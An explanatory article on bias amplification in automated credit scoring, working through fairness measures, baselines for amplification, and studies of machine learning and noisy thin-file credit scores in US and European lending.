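# Bias amplification in automated credit scoring and lending

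## How automated credit decisions work and what counts as amplifying a disparity

Automated credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders turn the estimate into a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by this likelihood, and use it to decide who gets a loan, how much and at what interest rate. In many countries, average scores differ between demographic groups, partly because income, wealth and past access to credit differ, and approvals and prices then differ too. Any measured difference between groups in scores, approvals or prices is a disparity, whatever its cause.

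Bias amplification occurs when the disparity in a model's output is larger than the disparity in a stated baseline. The term comes from research on image recognition, where Jieyu Zhao and colleagues reported in 2017 that a model trained on photographs showing more women than men cooking exaggerated the imbalance when it labelled new photographs. Their baseline was the training data. Lending has several possible baselines, and the same model can widen a disparity relative to one while narrowing it relative to another.

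### One application, from form to price

Suppose a person applies online for a one-year loan of $10,000. The applicant enters their income, employment, housing costs and the purpose of the loan. The lender then buys a report from one or more credit bureaus, companies that collect account records from lenders and sell them back (the large ones in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). The report lists the applicant's accounts, with their age, balances, limits and late payments, and any recent applications for credit. This applicant's oldest account is nine years old, their credit card balances are at 45% of the limits, and they missed one payment in the past year.

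US credit reports do not include race, but many of their entries correlate with it. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate). Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, list income, collateral, loan terms and neighbourhood among the variables that can act as proxies in lending data. Removing one proxy often has little effect, because the refitted model relies more on the variables that correlate with it.

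The lender, or a company that sells scoring software, built the model from past loans. Each row of the training data describes one past borrower on the day of the application and records whether they repaid or defaulted, which lenders often define as falling 90 days behind. Fitting the model means finding the settings that would have predicted those outcomes best. Lenders observe repayment only for people who got a loan, as Atif and Giudici also point out, so the model learns from accepted applicants but has to score everyone who applies. If lenders turned away most members of some group in the past, the training data hold little evidence about that group, and nobody finds out how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

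For this applicant the model returns an 8% chance of default. The lender compares this figure with a cutoff, the chance of default above which it refuses an application. The cutoff is a business decision based on expected profit. Let p be the chance of default, m the lender's margin on each dollar repaid after funding and running costs, and L the loss on each dollar in default. The expected profit per dollar is (1 − p)m − pL, which is positive as long as p is below m/(m + L). If the highest rate the lender is willing to charge leaves a margin of 10 cents on the dollar, and a default costs 60 cents, the break-even point is 0.10/0.70, or a 14.3% chance of default, so an applicant at 8% gets the loan.

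Many lenders also use risk-based pricing, charging higher interest rates to applicants with a higher predicted chance of default. The same formula gives the margin that just covers the risk, pL/(1 − p), which is 5.2 cents per dollar for this applicant and 1.2 cents for someone with a 2% chance of default. A model can therefore produce a disparity in the rates approved applicants pay, as well as in who is approved.

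In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a denial. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions (both duties are summarised in Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*). These duties influence which models lenders are willing to use.

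### Logistic regression, tree-based models and their users

Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of default, p, using the equation log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of default, and each weight multiplies those odds by a constant factor. If a missed payment in the past year has a weight of 0.69, it doubles the odds, because e^0.69 is about 2. The applicant above, at 8%, has odds of 0.087. Without the missed payment, the odds would be half that, and the chance of default would be 4.2%. A lender can identify the reasons for a refusal from the weights. But because the weights are fixed, a missed payment doubles the odds for everybody, whether their credit file is two years old or thirty, unless an analyst adds an exception by hand.

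Tree-based models find such exceptions automatically. A decision tree sorts past borrowers through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether their card balances exceed 60% of their limits or their oldest account is under two years old. For each final group, it predicts the share of members who defaulted. A single tree is crude and changes a lot with small changes in the data, so lenders combine hundreds. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model can capture, for example, that a missed payment matters a great deal in a short credit file and hardly at all in a long one. It usually predicts better than logistic regression but is too complex to interpret directly, so lenders use separate tools to work out which variables drove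 a given score.

The usual measure for comparing credit-scoring models is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three repayers have scores of 700, 640 and 600, and two defaulters have scores of 620 and 560. The repayer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every predicted chance of default would leave it unchanged, even though the lender would misprice loans based on those predictions.

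Estimates of how many lenders use machine learning depend on what the surveys count. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, an article in the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, reported that the use of AI for credit scoring rose between 2023 and 2024 among the large banks that the ECB supervises. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a set of ECB slides on meetings with 13 of those banks, reports that ten of them used AI for credit scoring, and that these ten made up about 67% of all the large banks that reported such systems in production. That implies about 15 banks, or 14% of the 110 that reported to the ECB for 2024. The ten mostly used tree-based models, none let a model keep learning after deployment, and none used generative AI for scoring. The 14% may leave out banks that score automatically with logistic regression, since Singh and colleagues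 note that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats that method as AI.

Broader surveys give much higher numbers. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI of some kind. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no share for it. In Britain, the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found 86% adoption, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The same survey found 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These figures cover any use of AI, including summarising documents. An unofficial worldwide survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026),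 found that 54% of respondents use AI in credit risk modelling, apparently including pilots. The ECB's figures are the closest fit for lending decisions in production at large European banks, and they point to a minority.

### Three measures of fairness on one set of numbers

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the same lender, and we know which of them would repay.

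| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Approved | 800 | 560 |
| Approved, and would repay | 760 | 520 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 56% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 84% | 65% |
| Default rate among the approved | 5% | 7.1% |

Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups. The model doesn't meet this standard because it approves 80% of applicants in one group and 56% in another. Analysts often express the difference as an approval ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most approved group. Here the ratio is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

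Equal opportunity means equal approval rates among people who would repay. It excludes people who would default because the lender has good reason to refuse them. The model also fails this test, since it approves 760 of A's 900 repayers (84%) but only 520 of B's 800 (65%). The lender therefore turns away 140 members of A and 280 members of B who would have repaid.

Calibration means that the same score implies the same chance of repayment in every group. Among the approved, 5% of A and 7.1% of B default, which looks like a failure of calibration, and one in B's favour, since the lender has accepted worse risks from B. But "approved" covers a range of scores, and the gap can arise from a score that is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model sorts applicants into four levels:

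| Chance of repayment at this score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 200 | approve |
| 90% | 300 | 360 | approve |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | refuse |
| 60% | 100 | 360 | refuse |

Each score means the same thing in both groups, and the totals match the first table. B's approved borrowers default more often only because a larger share of them are at the 90% level, just above the cutoff. Under the pricing formula above, they also pay a higher average margin, 4.7 cents per dollar compared with 3.3 cents in A, although the lender charges people with the same score the same price.

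The second table also shows that the approval ratio depends on the cutoff. If the lender approved only the top level, the ratio would fall to 0.40 with no change to any score. Atif and Giudici's main criticism of the common measures is that they assess a model together with a decision rule, so a more cautious bank can look less fair while using the same model. They sort the measures into three families: independence, which includes demographic parity; separation, which includes equal opportunity; and sufficiency, which covers whether predictions are equally reliable in every group. When groups repay at different rates, a lender can rarely satisfy all three at once.

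None of these measures covers what happens after a refusal. Fang and colleagues give the example of two rejected applicants, one of whom needs $200 more income to qualify and the other $400. They call it masked inequality when the larger burden falls systematically on one group. They measured the smallest weighted change each rejected applicant needed to reach the cutoff. On mortgage data, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even with models that satisfied the standard measures. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half, with a modest loss in predictive performance. A version that also accounted for how a change in one variable, such as income, alters others, such as the debt ratio, cut the gap by more than 90%, but with larger losses in accuracy and higher expected credit losses. The size of the gap depends on how one weights the difficulty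 of changing each variable, which is a matter of judgement.

### Four baselines for amplification

Measured against the real gap in repayment, the model in the example amplifies the disparity. Group B's members are 10 percentage points less likely to repay than group A's (80% against 90%), but 24 points less likely to get a loan (56% against 80%). A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 900 members of A and 800 of B, leaving the gap at 10 points. Much of the increase comes from the cutoff, because a lender that refuses everyone above a 14% chance of default turns away many people who would have repaid. Here it refuses 200 members of A, though only 100 people in that group would default, and 440 members of B, though only 200 would. Refusals are about double the defaults in both groups, which alone would widen the gap from 10 points to 20.

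Whether a lender counts as amplifying a disparity also depends on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the example, the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points in default rates to 24 in refusal rates. But B's members default 2 times as often as A's and are refused 2.2 times as often, so the amplification is only slight when measured as a ratio. In real lending, nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, so researchers have to estimate the true gap from people who got loans, at whatever price they paid.

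An older model makes an easier baseline, because a lender can run both models on the same applications. If the old model approved 78% of A and 50% of B, a gap of 28 points, a new model with a 24-point gap has narrowed the disparity in approvals but still amplifies the gap in repayment. Bono and colleagues (2021), whom Atif and Giudici cite, found that machine learning predicted better than logistic scorecards on a large UK credit dataset without systematically worsening fairness across groups. Atif and Giudici's own test compared logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on US mortgage data. The tree-based models did best on accuracy and Atif and Giudici's measure of fairness combined, but all four models made errors that were unevenly spread across groups. The two conclude that the disparity comes more from group differences in the lending data than from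 any one algorithm. Their mortgage records show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid, so their result concerns how well models reproduce past decisions.

When software replaces loan officers, the natural baseline is the officers' own decisions. If officers had approved 75% of A and 60% of B from the same 2,000 applications, the model would have widened a 15-point gap. The comparison is fair only if both judge the same applicants, and officers often have information the model lacks, from documents or from meeting the applicant. Many lenders also combine models with human judgment. At the banks in the ECB's workshops, models mostly supported a human decision, with small retail loans the main exception, so the disparity in the final decisions comes partly from the model and partly from the staff who accept or override its output.

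One can also compare a group with itself at an earlier time. Suppose the lender approves 56% of B this year and 52% the next, with the same model and cutoff. Refusals could cause this decline. A refused applicant has no new loan with which to build a credit record, and Fang and colleagues add that a denial can cut off the money a person needs to become more creditworthy. The lender meanwhile trains its next model on the people it accepted, a pool with fewer members of B. Approvals can also hurt borrowers, since those who default end up with worse scores.

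### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender enters race into its model or asks women for more paperwork than men. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks justification or has a less harmful substitute, and it requires no intent. In a disparate-impact claim, the claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, such as an approval ratio of 0.70. The lender must then show a business justification, which for a scoring model is usually that it predicts default. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The disparity need not exceed the real gap in repayment,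 so a lender can face a claim over a model that doesn't amplify that gap. In credit rules, this doctrine was called the effects test. Regulators removed it from those rules in 2026, and the change remains in dispute.

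## Machine learning in the US mortgage market: who gained from better prediction

When a lender replaces an older model with a more accurate one, the average predicted risk hardly changes, but individual applicants move up or down. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied which racial groups would benefit if US mortgage lenders moved from logistic regression to machine learning. They ran both methods on the same past loans, rather than observing lenders that switched, and compared the two predictions for each borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than other borrowers, and in a simple model of the mortgage market the switch widened the gaps in interest rates.

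### Two kinds of model on 9.4 million mortgages

The comparison needed data on both race and repayment, so the economists linked two sources. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report the race, ethnicity, sex and income of mortgage applicants, but not what happens to the loan afterwards. McDash, a commercial database, records each loan's payments, interest rate and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home), along with the borrower's credit score, but not the borrower's race.

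Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in slides on a draft of *Predictably Unequal?*, described the linked data, which covered 9.4 million loans of under $1 million each, made between 2009 and 2013. The original lenders either kept these loans or sold them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The error figures in the slides imply a default rate of about 0.7%.

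The older technology was logistic regression, in two versions. The plain version gave income, loan-to-value ratio and credit score one weight each. The other sorted each of the three into narrow bands, such as 20 points of credit score, and gave every band its own weight. This second version can fit a curve in any one variable but, unlike the random forest, can't find combinations of variables. All three models used the same variables, including the loan's purpose and term, the state, and whether there was a co-applicant, but not race. The economists also recalibrated the forest's output so that its predicted probabilities matched observed default rates.

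They trained the models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest raised R², the share of the variation in defaults that a model accounts for, by 14%. The absolute gain was small: AUC rose from 0.857 for the banded logistic regression to 0.863, which means the forest correctly ranked six or seven more of every 1,000 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter.

A small gain in accuracy can still change many individual predictions. Both methods match the average default rate, so a more accurate model spreads its predictions more widely around that average, and some people's predicted risk has to rise for others' to fall. In an article for the economics site VoxEU about an earlier draft, the economists reported that predicted risk fell for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

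### Flexibility and triangulation

None of the models used race, which was banned, so the economists proposed two other explanations, flexibility and triangulation. Flexibility means fitting the true curved relation between the permitted variables and default. If one group has more members on the parts of the curve where the older model understated risk, that group loses from the switch. Triangulation means reconstructing an excluded trait, such as race, from the permitted variables.

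A numerical example can show the effect of flexibility. Suppose a lender records one variable, x, the change in an applicant's income over the past year in units of $10,000. Large changes in either direction are a sign of unstable earnings, and the true chance of default is 0.05 + 0.05x². In group A, half the members have x = 0.5 and half have x = −0.5. In group B, half have x = 1.5 and half have x = −1.5. The chance of default is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 6.25% for everyone in A and 0.05 + 0.05 × 2.25 = 16.25% for everyone in B.

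A straight-line model can't represent this. Risk is as high at −1.5 as at 1.5, so the best-fitting line is flat and gives every applicant the average, 11.25%. A model that can fit a curve gives A 6.25% and B 16.25%. It predicts every applicant's risk correctly without any information about group membership.

The consequences for group B are still severe. With the straight line, the lender that has a break-even point of 14.3% and loses 60 cents on each dollar in default approves everybody at a margin of 7.6 cents on the dollar. With the curve, it charges A 4.0 cents and refuses all of B, although 84% of B would have repaid. The new model therefore creates a disparity that the older one did not. Its predictions do not amplify the actual difference in repayment, however, because the 10-point gap in predicted risk matches the real gap. The straight line had hidden that gap, and members of A paid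 a higher margin as a result. If A and B had swapped places on the curve, A would have lost instead.

Triangulation can produce the same scores. Suppose the applicants are the same, but income swings have no effect on default. Members of A default 6.25% of the time and members of B 16.25%, for a reason the lender doesn't record, such as B having less family wealth to fall back on. The straight line again gives everyone 11.25%. The flexible model again gives A 6.25% and B 16.25%, but only because the size of the swing reveals the group. A member of A whose income jumped by $15,000 would get a predicted risk of 16.25% because the swing resembles those in B, even though their true risk is 6.25%. VoxEU's article describes triangulation as sidestepping regulation, because the model picks up the link between race and default without having race as an input.

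Scores alone can't show whether the random forest is more accurate because it infers race from other variables (triangulation) or because it fits the permitted variables more flexibly. To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues started with logistic regression, added race as a variable, and then switched to the random forest, measuring the gain in accuracy at each step. If triangulation explained the gain, adding race to the logistic regression should capture nearly all of it. They also ran the steps in the opposite order.

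The example shows what to expect if the groups overlap. Suppose 80% of A have small income swings and the rest have large ones, and the reverse is true for B. The table gives the share of the total reduction in squared error that comes from adding group membership.

| True cause of default | Group added first | Group added after the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Income swings only (flexibility) | 36% | 0% |
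| Group only (triangulation) | 100% | 64% |

Adding group first captures 36% of the gain even when group has no effect of its own, because group is correlated with the income swings. A small share for race is therefore strong evidence against triangulation.

On the mortgage data, race accounted for a small share of the improvement in accuracy whether it was added before or after the random forest. Adding race first gave 3% to 9% of the improvement, depending on the measure of accuracy. Letting the effects of the other variables differ by race gave another 2% to 22%, and the random forest gave the remaining 69% to 92%. When the forest came first, it accounted for 90% to 94% and race for 6% to 10%.

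However, when the economists trained the models to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic from the same variables, the random forest did somewhat better than the banded logistic regression, with an R² of 0.081 against 0.062. This extra ability to infer race or ethnicity contributed little to predicting default.

These shares describe accuracy over all borrowers. Black and Hispanic borrowers are a minority of US mortgage holders, so an effect concentrated on them would barely register in the total. The 2022 article partly addresses this limitation, because it also attributes the changes in interest rates mainly to flexibility. If that is right, restricting proxies would do little about the disparity, because most of it comes from a more accurate reading of income, credit score and loan size. Those variables are not neutral either, and VoxEU's article raises the possibility that historic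 injustice explains why some groups more often have the combinations that predict default.

### Approvals went up and the rate gap widened

To get from predicted risk to loans, Fuster and colleagues assumed that lenders compete until they break even on each loan, so the interest rate makes the expected payment just cover the loan and the lender's cost of funds. The lender gets back the loan plus interest if the borrower repays, and if the borrower defaults, it recovers at most 75% of the home's value, less costs equal to 10% of the loan.

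For example, if a lender with a 4% cost of funds makes a $100,000 loan on a $125,000 home and the borrower defaults, the lender recovers $93,750 − $10,000 = $83,750. To break even, it has to charge 4.4% to a borrower with a 2% chance of default and 5.1% to one with a 5% chance. A higher rate also raises the chance of default, because higher payments are harder to keep up. The lender refuses the riskiest borrowers because it can't break even on them at any rate.

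This last step needs an estimate of how much a higher rate raises default, and the data contain only one rate per loan. Lenders may have charged more to people they had private reasons to doubt, which would make higher rates appear to raise default more than they do. The economists therefore used only fully documented loans sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, where lenders probably relied less on private judgement. They also scaled their estimate down, because it was about 1.7 times the causal effect that earlier research by Fuster and Willen implied.

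The 2020 slides give the results by group. The rates are in percentage points above or below the market average at the time of the loan.

| | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Average rate, logistic regression | Average rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
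| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Machine learning raised approval rates in every group, and most for Black borrowers, so their gap with White non-Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. But the interest rate gap between the two groups widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, that is a difference of roughly $300 a year instead of $210.

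Some of the change in rates comes from the new approvals. Black and Hispanic borrowers whom only the random forest accepts pay about 1 point more than the market average, which raises their group's average. But the gap also grew among borrowers whom both models accept. In that pool, the average rate for White and Asian borrowers fell from 0.10 to 0.12 points below the market average, while the rate for Black and Hispanic borrowers rose from 0.04 to 0.03 points below it.

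Rates also became more spread out within each group. The standard deviation rose from 0.365 to 0.461 percentage points among Black borrowers and from 0.296 to 0.356 among White non-Hispanic borrowers. Many Black borrowers would have got a cheaper loan from the new model, while others would have paid much more.

The approval figures are weaker evidence than the rates. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so 77.7% is the share of past Black borrowers whom the simulated lender would accept. The data leave out people whom real lenders refused between 2009 and 2013, when credit was tight after the financial crisis, and a better model could matter most to them.

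### Why other studies disagree

Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, simulated the same kind of switch, from logistic regression to combined models, on the credit files of 800,000 people in the UK. Both kinds of model performed better for some groups than for others, and the switch neither worsened nor removed these differences.

The two studies use different data (general credit files and mortgages) and different groups, since Bono and colleagues looked at gender, race, health status and deprivation. The difference in measure probably matters more. Bono and colleagues compared accuracy and error rates within each group, whereas Fuster and colleagues counted whose predicted risk went up. These measures can give completely different results. In the income-swing example, the straight line is wrong by 5 points for every member of A and B, and the curve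 is right for all of them. Switching to the curve improves accuracy equally for both groups, but it leaves everyone in A better off and everyone in B worse off. So the British finding doesn't contradict the American one, and a regulator who checks only error rates by group could miss a change in who pays more.

Who gains also depends on which older model the new one is compared with. Vamossy (2024) and a co-author compared a machine learning model with a credit score widely used in the United States, and found that the new model improved the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers. Their baseline was a commercial score rather than a logistic regression fitted to the same loans. The gain came from the new model's better handling of low-quality data, which is a separate cause of disparities from flexibility or triangulation.

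Studies of HMDA mortgage records have disagreed. According to Atif and Giudici, Agarwal and colleagues found a random forest fairer than logistic regression, while Babaei and colleagues found that race had little influence overall but a lot among applications for large loans. Both studies, like Atif and Giudici's own test, model lenders' past decisions, not repayment.

The clearest case of a newer model widening an approval gap comes from a smaller dataset of 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, which Alcarva (2026) used in the preprint *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*. Within 12 months, 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted, about 20 times the three-year rate in the mortgage data. The lender's variables included how often applicants logged in to its app, their online shopping, and psychometric tests. It had no record of ethnicity,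 so Alcarva inferred a disadvantaged group from surnames and clusters of postcodes, which puts some people in the wrong group.

Replacing logistic regression with a neural network raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792 and lowered the approval ratio for the disadvantaged group from 0.67 to 0.58. Gender gaps were small under logistic regression, with a ratio of 1.07.

Alcarva then tried three corrections:

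| Model and correction | How it works | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighing | Weights the training examples so that default is equally common in both groups | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Gradient boosting, adversarial debiasing | Penalises the model when a second model can guess the applicant's group from its workings | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| Neural network, reject-option adjustment | Changes decisions close to the cutoff to reduce the gap | not stated | 0.81 |

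All three bring the ratio above the 0.80 warning line and more than halve its distance from 1. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That conclusion also depends on the baseline. Reweighing lowers AUC by 1.1 points for a lender that already uses logistic regression. A lender that would otherwise have deployed the neural network loses 6.9 points, or 2.7 if it chooses the debiased gradient boosting model.

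The figures call for caution. Alcarva attributes the disparity to proxies and writes that no group feature was an input, but the listed weights for the logistic regression include one of 0.36 for the group, which raises the odds of default by 43%. If the model did use the group variable, part of the disparity came directly from it.

The approval figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Alcarva reports a ratio of 0.67 and a gap of 5.7 points, which together imply approval rates of about 17% and 12%. Alcarva counts an applicant as approved when the model predicts repayment, and about 85% repaid. A model that predicted repayment for so few people could be right at most a third of the time, but the reported accuracy is 78.5%. Perhaps the figures use different cutoffs. If the cutoffs also differ between models, some of the fall in the ratio from 0.67 to 0.58 could come from the models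 approving different numbers of people.

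## Thin credit files: when a score is less accurate for one group

A thin credit file, one with few accounts or a short history, gives any model little information. A more flexible model can extract more from the file, but it can't add information that the file lacks. In the United States, minority and low-income applicants are more likely to have thin files, and their scores are less accurate. Less accurate scores can amplify a real gap in repayment, and they can create a gap in approvals between two groups that repay equally often.

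### How noise changes who gets a loan

Suppose creditworthiness follows the same bell curve in groups A and B, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender sees only a score, which equals an applicant's true creditworthiness plus random error. The score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in creditworthiness. It is 0.9 in A, where most people have long credit records, and 0.5 in B, where most have thin files.

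The lender's best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is the average plus the reliability times the difference between the score and the average. An applicant with a score of 0.8 therefore gets an estimate of 0.72 in A and 0.40 in B. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender accepts the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. The estimates have a standard deviation of √0.9, or 0.95, in A and √0.5, or 0.71, in B. Because B's estimates tend to be closer to the average, fewer of them fall above a high cutoff or below a low one.

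| | Group A (reliability 0.9) | Group B (reliability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.5: approval rate | 30% | 24% |
| Cutoff 0.5: approval rate among people truly above the cutoff | 84% | 54% |
| Cutoff −0.5: approval rate | 70% | 76% |
| Cutoff −0.5: approval rate among people truly above the cutoff | 94% | 90% |

Noise therefore reduces a group's approvals only when the cutoff is above the group's average. When the cutoff is lower, 14% of B's members get a loan despite falling short of it, compared with 5% of A's.

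Noise in the scores harms the most creditworthy members of group B at either cutoff. At the higher cutoff, someone with a true value of 1, who is more creditworthy than 84% of people, has a 91% chance of approval in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

This result assumes that the lender adjusts for the noise in the scores. A lender that took every score at face value would approve 36% of B and 32% of A at the higher cutoff, because random error pushes more of B's scores to the extremes. US lenders are not allowed to use race to make the adjustment, but they can see how thin a file is.

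### Noisy data or a badly fitted model

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much credit score accuracy differs among US mortgage applicants. They linked the credit bureau TransUnion's 2009–2017 records on 50 million anonymised people to property deeds and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, putting all racial and ethnic minorities in one group, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

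They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. Its AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 7% lower, at 0.805, for minority applicants. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else.

A badly fitted model could cause such a gap. One formula for everyone may miss patterns that differ between groups, or the majority may dominate the training data. If so, fitting a separate model to each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, should narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson tried both on about 365,000 applicants, with 219 variables from the credit files. These are the AUCs of their gradient boosting models:

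| Training method | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither change made a real difference, and the results for random forests and logistic regression were similar. The remaining explanation was the data. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also lower for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people with none (0.82). About 43% of minority applicants had a thin file, compared with 30% of non-minority applicants. A thin file here means fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history. Such differences in file contents accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

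The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan records didn't change the gap. Another possible cause is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which makes a first default harder to predict. If that is right, longer credit records would close only part of the gap.

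### What equal accuracy would do to approvals

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that sees a noisy credit score and other information, such as the down payment. In the model, they then made the scores of minority and low-income applicants as precise as those of other applicants, leaving the groups' true risks unchanged.

| | Approval rate, actual precision | Approval rate, equal precision |
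|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Higher-income | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% |

Making scores equally precise across groups closes 47% of the approval gap for minority applicants but only 4% of the gap for low-income applicants. The reduction of about half that the paper's abstract reports for disadvantaged groups therefore holds only for minority applicants. Low-income applicants differ less from one another in true risk, so a score ranks them poorly even when it contains little noise, and removing that noise changes few decisions. Blattner and Nelson acknowledge that the low-income estimates are also less certain.

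Even the gain for minorities depends on how lenders respond. The model's estimates imply a score reliability of about 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others, a much smaller difference than in the example above. If the cutoff stayed the same, perfect scores would raise minority approvals by about one percentage point. Most of the eight-point gain comes from a lower cutoff. Lenders in the model set the cutoff where they break even, so they lower it when better scores reduce their losses. Real lenders might keep some of the savings.

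Scores can be noisier for minority groups without being too low on average. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, so it could use each person's recorded race instead of an estimate. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had recently been at least 90 days late on a debt or bill, compared with 36% of White Americans. Scores reflected only part of this difference. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers.

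The scores therefore understate the average gap in repayment between the groups. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce this pattern if the groups' true default rates differ. A noisy score can be too high for a group on average and still lead lenders to reject its reliable members, because it doesn't distinguish them from riskier people whose files look the same.

### Loans that nobody made

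Lenders can't easily correct noisy scores, because they see repayment only for people they approved. A group that lenders mostly refused in the past therefore continues to have noisy scores, which can lead to more refusals. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, meaning that past disparities in access to credit persist through the data.

Lenders usually respond with reject inference, an estimate of how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest version fits a model to accepted borrowers and applies it to everyone else. Suppose 400 people apply with identical thin files, loan officers accept 100, and five of those default. The model would assign a 5% chance of default to the other 300. But the true rate among the 300 might be 15% if the officers chose the 100 because they had seen steady payslips, or 5% or lower if they chose out of prejudice. The lender's records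 would be the same in either case, so analyzing them can't show which rate is right.

Blattner and Nelson instead looked at how refused mortgage applicants handled their credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans over the next two years. They found that 36% fell at least 90 days behind on some debt, compared with 10% of accepted applicants. About 9% of refused applicants had no credit product at all, so the method leaves out some of the people with the least data.

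How people repay other loans is also an imperfect guide to how they repay a mortgage. Among accepted applicants, only 42% of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, and the method missed 65% of the people who fell behind on the mortgage.

The economists used a natural experiment for their lending model. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 US law, regulators regularly examine how well banks serve lower-income areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an exam. The default rate among the extra borrowers is a measure of how risky applicants just below the normal cutoff are. About 6.9% of the extra minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the extra non-minority borrowers. The experiment provides no data on applicants far below the cutoff, whom banks refuse even before an exam.

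### How many Americans have no credit record

For a decade, researchers and companies cited an estimate by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut the figure to 13.5 million. The original dataset had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. A smaller correction raised the figure, because the first report had counted people as having a record when their file showed only an application for credit.

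| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Record and score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

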